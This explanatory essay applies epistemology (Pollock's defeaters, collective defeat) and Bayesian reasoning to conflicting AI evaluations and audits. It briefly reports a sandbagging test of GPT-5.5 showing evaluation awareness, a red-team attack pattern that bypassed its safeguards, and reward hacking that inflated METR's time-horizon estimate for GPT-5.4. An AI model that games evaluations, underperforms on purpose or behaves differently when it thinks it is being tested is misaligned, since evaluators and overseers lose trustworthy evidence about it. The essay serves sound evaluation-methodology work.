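# How to reconcile reliable sources that disagree, such as audits and evaluations

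## What it means for two reliable sources to conflict

A source is anything whose report people take as evidence, such as a witness, a thermometer, a laboratory test or an inspector. Sometimes two sources with good records give conflicting reports, and whoever relies on them has to work out what, if anything, to believe. Judges and physicians have long faced this problem, and philosophers and statisticians have theories about it. It has recently become a practical problem in testing artificial intelligence, where several organisations may examine the same model and reach different conclusions.

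In an invented example, two evaluators, A and B, test an AI model for a dangerous capability, breaking into a company's computer network without human help. Before the tests, well-informed people put the chance that the model has this capability at 20%. This figure is the prior, the probability of a claim before the reports come in. A reports that the model has the capability, and B reports that it does not. In past cases where the truth later came out, each evaluator had reported the capability in 90% of the models that had it and in 10% of the models that lacked it.

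### Reliability as a long-run rate

When we call A reliable, we are describing many cases rather than this one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman built a theory of justified belief on this idea in 1979. Roughly, it holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that "mostly" can mean a frequency, over what has actually happened, or a propensity, which also covers what would happen in other possible circumstances. The rate must be well above one half but need not reach 100%.

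Sources that are less than 100% reliable can be wrong in any given case, so even reliable ones will sometimes contradict each other. Suppose the errors of A and B are independent, meaning that an error by A on a model doesn't change the chance that B is wrong about it. If the model has the capability, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that A finds it and B misses it, and a 9% chance of the reverse. The chances are the same for a model without the capability, so A and B would disagree on 18% of models even when both perform to their usual standard.

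A record also applies to a class of cases, and it is not always obvious which class. Philosophers call this the generality problem. In Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's example, a man named Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process that produced his belief could be described as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple in good light, and each has its own rate of success. Similarly, B's 90% might come from short question-and-answer tests and be a poor guide to its skill with tasks that run for hours. Records also go out of date. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, and an evaluator's methods could just as easily become less reliable as the models change.

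Each evaluator needs two percentages because a single rate of correct answers can make a worthless test look good. Bland (2008), in *Measurement in Health and Disease*, gives an artificial case of 100 people, five of whom have a disease. One test detects four of the five and raises five false alarms, so it is right for 94 people. A second test is always negative, so it is right for 95 people but finds no cases. Bland therefore separates sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, from specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. The first test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of about 5%, while both rates are zero for the second.

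Judging AI evaluators by their hit rate has the same problem. As long as few models have a dangerous capability, an evaluator could build an excellent record by never finding one. The two numbers don't always produce a ranking either. Another test in Bland's example finds only two of the five cases but raises no false alarms. Whether it is better than the test that finds four cases and raises five false alarms depends on which kind of mistake matters more. The assumption that A and B match on both numbers is stronger than "equally good records" might suggest. The two numbers also determine the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a report counts as evidence.

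### Repeatability and validity

Specialists in psychological testing use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean getting the same result when a test is repeated. "Repeatability" is a less confusing name for this. Suppose a school uses a spelling test to measure intelligence. The test may rank the same children in the same order every week and still lack validity, meaning that it does not measure the attribute the school takes it to measure. Testers call that attribute the construct, to distinguish it from the score.

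AI testing relies heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of what it is meant to measure. Repeatable results also do not guarantee that evaluators agree. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a language model serving as judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's built-in scoring on only 56.2% of the same 2,160 episodes.

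Validity is harder to check than repeatability, because there is rarely a trusted measure to check against. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead compared benchmarks with one another. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks with the same declared subject ranked the models alike. Agreement was often weak for safety subjects. BBQ-accuracy, for example, is presented as a measure of bias, but its ranking of the models was closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, so it may be measuring reasoning. The method cannot prove this, because weak agreement can also mean that the benchmarks' makers understood the subject in different but defensible ways.

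The records of A and B meet a demanding standard because they count correct answers about the capability itself, not consistent scores. Real evaluators will seldom have such a record, since the truth about a model's capability may never become known in a form that anyone can count.

### Defeaters

A source's good record is ordinarily enough to justify believing what it reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend, a highly reliable sports reporter, who tells you that your team won last night. You have no reason to doubt her, and you are justified in believing her. Philosophers dispute whether you need positive grounds for trusting a speaker or may trust her by default, but both sides agree that you must have no undefeated defeater, meaning no remaining reason to think that her report is false or unlikely to be true.

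A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the philosopher John Pollock with the usual division into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the ground for the belief does not support it, whether or not the belief is false. Pollock remarks in *Justification and Defeat* that everyone in the field had recognised rebutting defeaters, but some had overlooked that there were others.

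The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives an example of each. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that one is there. The owner tells her that there are no sheep in the field, which rebuts her belief. In the second example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red and believes they are red, until the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. This undercuts the visitor's belief. The widgets may still be red, since red things also look red in red light, but their appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

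Defeat also comes in degrees. A man hears pattering at the window, sees drops on the glass and believes it is raining. His wife walks in dry and says the neighbour is spraying the house with a hose. He loses his justification for believing it is raining if he has no reason to doubt her, but only some of it if she has the look she gets when she is teasing him.

In the running example, each report rebuts the belief that the other would otherwise justify. Philosophers call it collective defeat when equally strong conflicting conclusions all lose their justification. But if someone found that B's test environment lacked a file that any model would need to finish the task, that discovery would undercut B's negative result without giving any reason to think that the model has the capability.

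Sometimes the undercutting evidence comes from the same test as the result it weakens. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment. This recognition, which evaluators call evaluation awareness, makes the good behaviour weaker evidence of how the model would act elsewhere, though it does not show that the model would underperform there.

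### What evaluations, red teams and audits deliver

Evaluators A and B both answer yes or no, but real examinations of AI models produce less uniform results. An evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and it produces a score. The score depends on the model, but also on the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retries during the test. It also depends on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out the model's best performance. Both can change the score substantially. OpenAI cites a cyber evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million tokens, so a score obtained under such conditions is a lower bound on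 what the model can do.

In red-teaming, people or systems act as opponents and deliberately search for failures. The institute's red team found one attack pattern that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious query OpenAI had provided. One such success shows that the weakness exists. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill and even experts may miss a new method of attack, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, concedes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

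An audit is an assessment of a system, or of its developer's claims, against a stated standard by someone other than the builder. It may cover more than the model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers the safety and security practices of whole companies. When an audit examines a developer's case for safety, the auditor is judging an argument. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work holistic review. The reviewer starts from a claim, such as that a model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons, and traces the reasoning back to the test results, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. A common fault is to treat a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none.

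An auditor's rejection of a safety argument is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it removes a reason to think the model is safe without showing that the model is dangerous. Approval doesn't prove that the model is safe either, because a reviewer who reads documents without running tests can approve sound reasoning that rests on a badly run experiment.

### Three kinds of conflict

Many apparent conflicts disappear once each party states its result in full. A might find that the model broke into the network in a harness that saved its progress and retried failed steps, while B finds that the model failed in a plain harness with a tenth of the budget. Both findings can be true. OpenAI notes that a model may complete a task of many steps in the richer harness but never in the simpler one. The reports are compatible only if neither claims more than its test showed. If B concludes that the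 model would fail in any setup an able attacker might use, A's success contradicts that conclusion.

Suppose next that A and B agree to test exactly the same claim, that the model can break into networks of a certain type when given the best harness and budget an able attacker could be expected to have. Each designs and runs its own tasks. A's yes and B's no now contradict each other, so at least one of them is wrong, but each evaluator has seen runs that the other has not. Conflicts of this kind can arise from what the Frontier Model Forum calls robustness assessments, in which outsiders test a developer's claims by methods they choose themselves. The forum adds that evaluators' results are hard to compare because they have no common technical standards. It can take some work to establish that two evaluators were examining the same claim.

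The remaining possibility is that both sources have the same evidence and still draw incompatible conclusions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Counting every run scored as a success, the estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut the evaluator did not intend. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR made both calculations itself, but if two organisations had each published one, they would have conflicted despite having identical records. Sharing data could not have resolved the conflict, because they would have disagreed about which successes to count.

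Two competent, careful people can agree on a measurement and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Bland describes a blood test that helps to tell a heart attack from unstable angina, a less severe condition. In his sample, a cut-off of 100 gives a sensitivity of 96% and a false-positive rate of 38%, while a cut-off of 200 gives 93% and 9%. If two clinics used these different cut-offs, they would give opposite diagnoses to a patient whose reading is 150. A similar disagreement can arise in what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, when an outside reviewer reads a developer's own test results and rejects the developer's conclusion.

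Two sources can also share part of their evidence. If A repeated B's evaluation with the same prompts and scoring, A's runs would be new, but any flaw in B's method would affect them too.

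## Whether a conflict leaves either source believable

Someone who trusts both A and B now has one reason to believe that the model can break into networks and another to believe that it can't. Pollock worked out in detail what such a person may still believe. He needed exact rules because he wanted to program a computer system, OSCAR, to draw conclusions that later evidence might overturn.

### How two arguments defeat each other

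Some reasons guarantee their conclusions. For example, if a model solved all ten tasks in a test, it solved the first one. Most reasons are defeasible, meaning that they create only a presumption in favour of a conclusion. New information can remove the presumption even though the reason remains true. A's report is a defeasible reason to believe that the model has the capability. If we later stop believing that it does, it will still be true that A reported it.

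*Justification and Defeat* represents reasoning as a graph whose points are steps in an argument. An inference link runs from a premise to the conclusion it supports, and a defeat link runs from one step to another that it defeats. In the running example, two points are premises, that A reported the capability and that B reported its absence. The other two are the conclusions these reports support. Each conclusion is a reason to deny the other, so defeat links run between them in both directions.

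In a simple graph, three rules settle whether each step is defeated or undefeated:

1. A premise that rests on nothing else in the graph and has no defeat link pointing at it is undefeated.
2. A conclusion is undefeated if all its premises are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated.
3. A conclusion is defeated if one of its premises is defeated or one of its defeaters is undefeated.

The two premises are therefore undefeated, but the status of each conclusion depends on the status of the other. The rules allow A's conclusion to stand while B's is defeated, or the reverse. Pollock calls each consistent way of filling in the graph a status assignment, and he counts a conclusion as undefeated only if it is undefeated in every assignment. Neither A's conclusion nor B's meets this test, so both are defeated. Under his principle of collective defeat, all the arguments in a set are defeated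 if each has a defeater within the set and no undefeated argument from outside the set defeats any of them.

In Pollock's example, two equally reliable friends disagree about the weather. Smith says that it is raining, Jones says that it is a fine sunny day, and there is no other evidence. Pollock thinks it obvious that you should believe neither. Some artificial intelligence researchers disagreed, arguing that a program with a decision to make should pick an answer at random rather than do nothing. Pollock replied that they had confused believing with acting. Picking at random is sensible when two picnic sites are equally good, but it may be disastrous when a doctor cannot tell which of two diseases a patient has, because treating the wrong one could do more harm than no treatment. A reasoner can tell these cases apart only if it first admits ignorance instead of picking a belief.

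The tie between A and B is based only on their two reports. The prior of 20% favors B, and weighing it properly requires numerical degrees of confidence.

A's error rate alone does not defeat its report. Pollock supposes that colour vision is 99.9% reliable. Among 10,000 judgements of colour, at least one is then almost certainly wrong, and nobody can say which. If that were enough to defeat each judgement, hardly any belief based on defeasible reasons would be justified. Pollock would not even be justified in believing that Alaska exists, because he has only read about it. He concludes that the argument from "some of these are wrong" to "this one is wrong" must itself be defeated. Unlike A's error rate, B's report concerns this particular model, and whatever supports it counts directly against A's answer.

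### What survives the tie

Since the premises are undefeated, readers are still justified in believing that A and B reported what they did. The two conclusions contradict each other, so exactly one of the evaluators is wrong, and readers can believe this without knowing which. If the evaluators had given different estimates of a quantity, such as 6 hours and 13 hours, both could be wrong, and it would follow only that at least one was.

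Findings shared by both reports also remain believable. Suppose both state that the model found an unpatched server within the first hour. No defeat link points at this finding, so the conflict over the break-in does not affect it.

Agreement is worth less when it depends on the disputed conclusions. Suppose one official accepts A's report and predicts that the developer will delay the model's release because it is dangerous. Another accepts B's report and predicts a delay because the model is too weak to sell. Pollock's graph has a separate point for each argument, and each argument starts from a defeated conclusion, so the prediction is unjustified so far. It would be justified if there were good grounds, apart from the two reports, for expecting a delay whether or not the model has the capability.

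A contradiction also threatens unrelated beliefs, because in classical logic anything follows from it. "The model has the capability" implies "either the model has the capability or Paris is in Spain". Combined with "the model lacks the capability", that implies Paris is in Spain. An earlier version of Pollock's theory could not stop such arguments from defeating every other belief. Status assignments stop them because no assignment accepts both A's conclusion and B's, so an argument that uses both fails in every assignment. Pollock calls this outright defeat, and an argument defeated outright cannot defeat anything else. A's conclusion is only provisionally defeated, because one assignment accepts it.

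### Evidence that one test was broken

Suppose an engineer discovers that B's test environment did lack a file that any model would have needed, which undercuts B's result. Nothing counts against the discovery, so B's conclusion is now defeated in every assignment, and no undefeated conclusion conflicts with A's. A's conclusion is therefore justified again, with the same support it had before B reported. The discovery is a defeater-defeater, meaning that it defeats what had defeated A's conclusion.

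The engineer might have looked in the wrong folder and missed the file. Her discovery would then be a misleading defeater, which removes a justification but leads people away from the truth. B's report is also misleading if A was right. Pollock counts even misleading defeaters, because what people are justified in believing depends on the information they have and the reasoning they have done so far. So anyone who has heard the engineer and has no reason to doubt her may disregard B. Once a colleague points out her mistake, A and B are tied again.

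On this kind of account, each new defeater in a chain reverses the result. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, doubt that chains work so neatly. They expect later defeaters to matter less and less, because it takes more effort to think of a defeater of a defeater of a defeater and to see why it matters.

Evaluators may also attack each other's methods. If evaluator A distrusts B only because of A's own tests, and B distrusts A only because of B's own tests, the two charges defeat each other and neither is believable. Now suppose A calls B unreliable, B calls C unreliable and C calls A unreliable. If A's charge stands, B's falls, so C's stands and A's must fall, which means there is no consistent way to mark each charge as standing or falling. Pollock handles this by allowing some charges to be left unmarked where necessary, and none of the three ends up justified. In *Defeasible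 Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), he says it always bothered him that circles of odd length reach the same answer as even ones in a different way.

### Reports of unequal strength

So far the two reports have been equally good. Suppose instead that, on an invented scale, A's report supports its conclusion with a strength of 7 and B's with a strength of 5. Pollock argues that such strengths can't work like probabilities, because an engineer may rely on a girder size calculated from 100 independent measurements, each 99% likely to be right, even though the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. He proposes that an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or step. If A's tasks deserve a 9 but its scoring deserves only a 7, the argument gets a 7. This rates long arguments generously, since a safety case with a hundred slightly doubtful steps comes out as strong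 as a case with one such step.

Pollock at first held that defeat was all or nothing. A weaker argument left a stronger one untouched, so A's conclusion would have kept its 7. He changed his mind because of lotteries with unequal chances. Suppose ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and each of nine other tickets has a chance of about one in nine. It seems reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose. Now suppose the lottery has 10,000 tickets. Ticket 1 has the same chance as before, but each of the others has a chance of only about one in 10,000. The reason to believe that ticket 1 will lose is as good as before, but there is now almost as good a reason to believe that each of the other tickets will lose, and if they all lose, ticket 1 must win. Pollock finds the belief less well justified in the second lottery because this counterargument diminishes it, though it is too weak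 to defeat it.

He writes J(x, y) for the justification that remains when a conclusion has support of strength x and faces a counterargument of strength y. He assumes that J(x, 0) = x, that nothing remains when y is at least as large as x, and that adding the same amount to both x and y doesn't change J. If y is smaller than x, we can subtract y from both, which gives J(x, y) = J(x − y, 0) = x − y. So A's conclusion keeps a strength of 2 and B's keeps none. The lotteries make it plausible that a weaker counterargument takes away some justification, but the result that it takes away exactly its own strength depends on the assumption about equal additions. That assumption also implies that 102 against 100 leaves as much justification as 7 against 5.

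Suppose all the reports again have a strength of 7, and a third evaluator, C, agrees with A. Pollock denies that separate reasons for the same conclusion add up. He counts only the strongest, so A and C together still have a strength of 7, which B's 7 cancels.

In his example, Brown tells you that someone has assassinated the president of Fredonia, an imaginary country, and Smith then tells you the same. Smith's report makes the news more likely to be true if people in their community speak independently, but less likely if they confirm each other's stories only when they are lying. The effect depends on how often a claim is true when two people make it, which you can't work out from how often each of them is right alone. If we know how often A and C are right when they agree against B, we should reason from that figure, which may favor their two reports over B's one. If C only reran A's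 tasks, its agreement will add little.

Pollock's general rule for reasoning from rates is to use the rate for the most specific class we know about. An insurer who knows that 3% of female drivers have an accident each year, but that 10% of reckless female drivers do, should use 10% for a woman known to be reckless. Similarly, suppose B is right about 90% of models overall but only 60% when the tasks run for hours. If the disputed test involved such tasks, the 60% figure undercuts the argument from B's overall record.

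Although reasons for one conclusion do not add up, a rebutting and an undercutting defeater can. In the earlier example, A's argument had a strength of 7 and B's had a strength of 5. If there is also a doubt about A's scoring, with a strength of 3, B's report alone would reduce A's conclusion to 2, and the doubt alone would reduce it to 4. Together they have a strength of 8, so A's conclusion has no strength left. The doubt also weakens A's argument against B's conclusion from 7 to 4, which leaves B's conclusion with a strength of 1. Pollock calls this combined effect collaborative defeat. Examples had convinced him of it before he found that his formula implied it.

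### Whether a defeated report can still cast doubt

Suppose Jones and Smith heard this morning's weather forecast and you did not. They disagree about whether it predicted rain, and you trust them equally. You then hear a different forecast, which says that it will stay dry. Jones's account gives you some reason to expect rain, but Smith's defeats that reason. Can you reasonably believe the second forecast?

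Under the 1994 rules, you may not believe the second forecast. Jones's account is only provisionally defeated, and in the assignment that accepts it, it supports rain, which conflicts with that forecast. Other writers call such arguments zombies because they are defeated but can still defeat other arguments. Under the subtraction formula, you may believe the second forecast, because a conclusion with no remaining strength subtracts nothing from it. Pollock says that he has "some inclination" to accept this, but he does not find it obvious, and the participants at a workshop where he raised the question could not agree.

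The same question arises if A's disputed finding would imply that the model puts ordinary company networks at risk, while a separate study concludes that such networks are safe. Under the formula, the study's conclusion is as well justified as if A had never reported. That seems too favourable to the study, because even if A's report no longer counts as a reason, nobody has ruled out that the model has the capability, and this makes the study's conclusion less secure.

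### Whether B's report also undercuts A's

The two reports rebut each other, but McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, points out that a single piece of information could in principle both rebut a belief and undercut it. B's report appears to do both. Pollock's test for an undercutting defeater is whether it gives a reason to doubt that A would have reported the capability only if the model had it. If B is right, A reported a capability that wasn't there, so B's report seems to give such a reason. But this doubt about A depends entirely on B's answer being correct, and A's report defeats that answer, so the doubt adds nothing to the rebuttal. B's report undercuts A's independently only if it contains something that would count against A's test whichever answer is right, such as evidence that A left a password where the model could find it. The conflict alone is also weak evidence about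 A's general reliability, since evaluators with these records should disagree on 18% of models.

Philosophers also dispute what a person must believe about herself before anything can undercut her belief. In *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, Sturgeon describes a worker who sorts objects on a conveyor belt. She thinks she tells them apart by sight, but she actually uses smell. Someone she trusts tells her she is having random hallucinations of smell. Sturgeon argues that she may rationally keep her beliefs about the objects, because she doesn't think they depend on smell. In his view, news that a source is untrustworthy undercuts a belief only if the person thinks her belief depends on that source.

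McGrath accepts this for beliefs that come directly from perception, but not for beliefs inferred from other beliefs. Both writers discuss a pollster who finds that 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen Texans say they will vote Republican and infers that roughly 87% of all Texans will. The pollster then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. McGrath says the inference is now improper whatever the pollster believes about his own mind, even if he is mistaken about where his opinion came from.

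McGrath's and Sturgeon's accounts differ when an official believes in the capability because A reported it, but has convinced herself that she relies on her own reading of the test logs. If she learns that A's test was broken, her belief is undercut on McGrath's account but not on Sturgeon's. McGrath's answer fits the case better, because A's report was the only actual basis for her belief. An office that records which reports each conclusion depends on will seldom have to choose between the two accounts.

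### Groundless doubts and unread reports

Pollock holds that only reasons can be defeaters. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey instead distinguishes doxastic defeaters, which are doubts or beliefs that a person actually has, whether or not they are justified, from normative defeaters, which are doubts or beliefs that the person ought to have, given her evidence. Graham and Lyons present this division in order to reject it.

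An official might suspect, without evidence, that a rival company bribed A. Graham and Lyons think it is plainly wrong that this suspicion would be a doxastic defeater and remove her justification for believing A's report. Her beliefs conflict, so she should drop the suspicion and can keep her well-supported belief in the report.

Their objection to normative defeaters uses a case like that of A and B. Edwina calls David from outside and tells him that it is raining. Fiona then calls and says that it isn't. David has no reason to trust one more than the other, but he goes on believing Edwina. His belief is clearly defeated. Since he doesn't believe Fiona, on Lackey's account the defeater has to be something he ought to believe, namely that it is not raining. But David ought not to believe anything about the weather, and someone with only A's and B's reports is in the same position.

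Graham and Lyons are reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Conflicting sources are awkward for this theory because, if learning from A is a reliable process, B's report does not change how the belief came about. Goldman answered that a belief is defeated if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her not to hold it. The philosopher Bob Beddor objected with a case of someone who irrationally distrusts a reliable source. An official who distrusted B in this way would keep believing A's report whatever B said, so under Goldman's test her belief is not defeated, although it surely is.

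Graham and Lyons therefore ask what an available process would justify the official in believing, not what she would actually believe. B's report then defeats her belief despite her distrust. The process can work only from mental states she is already in, so if the report is lying unopened on her desk, it defeats nothing, just as an unopened encyclopedia does not justify her in believing everything printed in it. Other philosophers use "normative defeater" for evidence a person does not have but should have. On their view, an official whose job includes reading B's report may lose her justification before she opens it. Alternatively, one can call her negligent for not reading it and still say that her belief fits the evidence she has.

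In the basic case, where someone has read and understood two equal but conflicting reports, neither conclusion is justified under either Pollock's view or the reliabilist version.

### Rules that conflict

Starting from rules about what to believe can lead to a similar result. One such rule is that you ought to believe whatever a reliable evaluator reports. Applied to both A and B, this rule requires you to believe a contradiction. Knoks, in *Epistemic conflicts and the form of epistemic rules*, examines two ways of repairing such rules. One adds a hedge, such as "unless an equally reliable evaluator denies it". The other makes the rule contributory, so that a report merely counts in favour of believing what it states.

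Knoks gives contributory rules relative weights. A rule is triggered when its condition holds, and two rules are contrary when they support inconsistent beliefs. A triggered rule binds only if no contrary triggered rule weighs at least as much. If the rules supporting conflicting reports A and B have equal weight, neither binds, so you are not required to believe either report, which is the same result as in collective defeat.

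The results differ when the weights are unequal. If A's report carries slightly more weight, the rule in its favour binds, and you ought to believe A just as if B had never reported. Pollock held much the same view before he considered the biased lotteries. His later formula would leave A's conclusion barely justified. The model of binding rules is enough if you only need to know which answer to accept, but it doesn't distinguish a narrow advantage from a wide one.

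### Knowledge that survives a misleading report

Suppose A's report is correct and someone learns of the capability from it, then reads B's mistaken report. Many philosophers think she no longer knows about the capability, because knowledge requires having no undefeated defeaters, meaning unanswered reasons to doubt what one believes. Baker-Hytch and Benton deny this requirement in *Defeatism Defeated*.

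Part of their case is a dilemma about evidence, which they illustrate with the red-looking widgets in the factory. Before anyone mentions red lamps, the visitor knows that the widgets are red. If this knowledge is part of his evidence, the probability that they are red, given his evidence, is 100%, and news about the lamps cannot lower it. If his evidence is only that the widgets look red, the news can lower the probability, but then it is hard to see how he knew their colour, because the appearance fits their being red no better than it fits their merely looking red.

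A's record illustrates the second half of the dilemma. A reports the capability in 90% of the models that have it. If the hypothesis is instead that this model lacks the capability and A reported it anyway, the probability of A's report is 100%, because the hypothesis includes the report. In this sense, A's report favours a false alarm over the capability itself.

This is less damaging than it looks. The false-alarm hypothesis predicts the report perfectly only because the report is part of the hypothesis. Before the test, its probability was 8% (0.8 × 0.1), compared with 20% for the capability, so the capability can still be the more likely explanation after A's report. Baker-Hytch and Benton accept that evidence of this kind may raise a claim's probability. They object that if knowledge requires only a high enough probability, it can survive a defeater that lowers the probability without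 taking it below the threshold. This counts against the rule that every undefeated defeater destroys knowledge, but a strong one still might, and B's report is as strong as A's.

Baker-Hytch and Benton have another argument, addressed to philosophers who think that knowledge depends on how a belief is connected to the facts. If A's method was reliable when it produced the belief, misleading evidence that arrives later does not make that method unreliable. They credit this point to Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who holds that a person who ignores such evidence may still know but is being unreasonable, because the habit of ignoring contrary evidence will deprive her of knowledge in the long run, when that evidence is not misleading. Baker-Hytch and Benton add their own explanation, based on the norm that one ought to believe only what one knows.

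On this view, whether the person who keeps believing A's report still has knowledge depends on which evaluator was right. If A was right, she may still have it, although on Pollock's account she has lost her justification. If B was right, she never had it. She cannot tell which evaluator was right, so the possibility that she still knows gives her no reason to keep trusting A over B. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it is also doubtful that A's report alone could have given her knowledge.

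## How far conflicting reports should move confidence

Under Pollock's rules, someone who has only A's and B's reports should believe neither conclusion. That leaves open how likely the model is to have the capability, and an official deciding whether to restrict the model may need a figure. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, provides one.

### Two equal reports and a prior

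The rule is easiest to use with odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false. A prior of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

A reports the capability in 90% of the models that have it and in 10% of those that lack it, so its positive report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25, or the probability from 20% to 69%. B reports no capability in 10% of the models that have it and in 90% of those that lack it, so its negative report has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and returns the odds to 0.25. Reading B first would lower the probability from 20% to just under 3%, and A's report would then return it to 20%.

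Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 have the capability and 800 lack it. A says yes and B says no for 9% of each group, which is 18 models with the capability and 72 without it. So of the 90 models on which the evaluators disagree in this way, 18, or 20%, have the capability.

Two equal and opposite reports cancel each other, so confidence should stay at the prior, whether that was 20% or 50%. An official who moved from 20% to 50% would be multiplying the odds by 4, which treats the conflict itself as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. The cancellation is exact here because A and B have the same error rates and each errs equally often in both directions.

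### What a disagreement reveals about the sources

This calculation assumed that the evaluators' records were known. Suppose instead that each evaluator has an 80% chance of being good, which means it judges 90% of models correctly. Otherwise it guesses and gets half of them right. An official hears that A and B disagree about whether a model has the capability, but not yet which of them reported it. Two good evaluators disagree about 18% of models, while any pair that includes a guesser disagrees about 50%.

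| Evaluators | Chance beforehand | Chance they disagree | Product | Chance after the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 64% | 18% | 11.52% | 39% |
| Only A good | 16% | 50% | 8% | 27% |
| Only B good | 16% | 50% | 8% | 27% |
| Both guessing | 4% | 50% | 2% | 7% |

Dividing each product by their total, 29.52%, gives the last column. A is good in the first two rows, so the chance that A is good has fallen from 80% to about 66%. The chance that B is good has fallen by the same amount.

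The figures change again when the official learns who said what. With a prior of 20%, A's yes is more surprising than B's no. If only A is good, the chance that A says yes and B says no is 13%, but if only B is good, it is 37%. Reworking the table with these chances gives A a 53% chance of being good and B a 79% chance. The official therefore loses trust mostly in the evaluator who contradicts prior opinion. That is reasonable if the prior was well founded, but a mistaken prior will make an accurate evaluator look bad. The probability of the capability still returns to 20%, because the official trusted both evaluators equally at the start and their reports cancel.

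The disagreement partly undercuts both reports, in the previous section's sense, because it gives the official some reason to doubt each evaluator before she knows which answer is right. If evaluators who are good or guessing tend to stay that way, she also has reason to doubt their reports on other models. Before the disagreement, a positive report from A about a new model with a prior of 20% would have raised the probability to 53%. Now that A's chance of being good is 66%, the same report raises it only to 45%. When the error rates are already known, a disagreement doesn't weaken later reports in this way.

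Each further disagreement lowers confidence by less. If the official still hears only that A and B disagreed, a second disagreement on a different model lowers each evaluator's chance of being good to 55%, and a third lowers it to 49%. It never falls below 44%, because even endless disagreements show only that at least one of the two is guessing. To find out which, she would need another source or some models for which the truth is known.

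Conflict should lower confidence more when the sources may share the same fault. Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, a philosophy dissertation at MIT, describes a patient whose doctor reads an MRI scan and diagnoses a fracture. Two more doctors then read the same scan, and one says fracture while the other says sprain. Their disagreement suggests that the scan is hard to read, which is also a reason to doubt the first doctor. As an invented numerical example, suppose that a fracture and a sprain were equally likely at first, and that there is an 80% chance the scan is clear. If it is clear, each doctor is right 90% of the time; otherwise, all three are guessing. The first diagnosis alone makes a fracture 82% likely, but after all three diagnoses it is 74% likely. If each doctor had used a separate scan of the same uncertain quality, the two later diagnoses would have cancelled out,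 leaving the figure at 82%.

### A third report

Suppose a third evaluator, C, has the same known error rates as the other two and sides with A. If C's errors are independent of theirs, its report has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the odds go from 0.25 to 2.25 and the probability rises from 20% to 69%. If C merely repeats whatever A says, it would side with A whether or not A was right, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

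Between these two cases, the probability depends on how often C would repeat A's mistakes. Suppose C copies A half the time and otherwise runs an independent test. When A's yes is correct, C agrees 95% of the time. When A's yes is a false alarm, C agrees 55% of the time. The ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, so the probability rises only to 30%. Even if C copied A one time in ten, the probability would reach only 54%. Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence because they rarely make the same mistake, and a little copying makes shared mistakes much more common.

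*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) examines the argument that majorities are worth following because a group deciding by majority rule can be right more often than its individual members. If three independent evaluators are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. But this average includes unanimous votes. When the three split, two opposing votes cancel, so if both answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single evaluator whom nobody has contradicted.

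Counting the independent reports in this way departs from Pollock, who held that separate reasons for a conclusion do not combine to strengthen it. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) criticise a similar rule from the study of argument, which treats a conclusion as only as strong as its best supporting argument. Under that rule, one witness supports a conclusion as strongly as that same witness plus thousands of independent witnesses who are only slightly less reliable. Pollock was right that the value of a second witness depends on how the two are related, but when we know the relation, we can calculate the value.

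### How sources come to share errors

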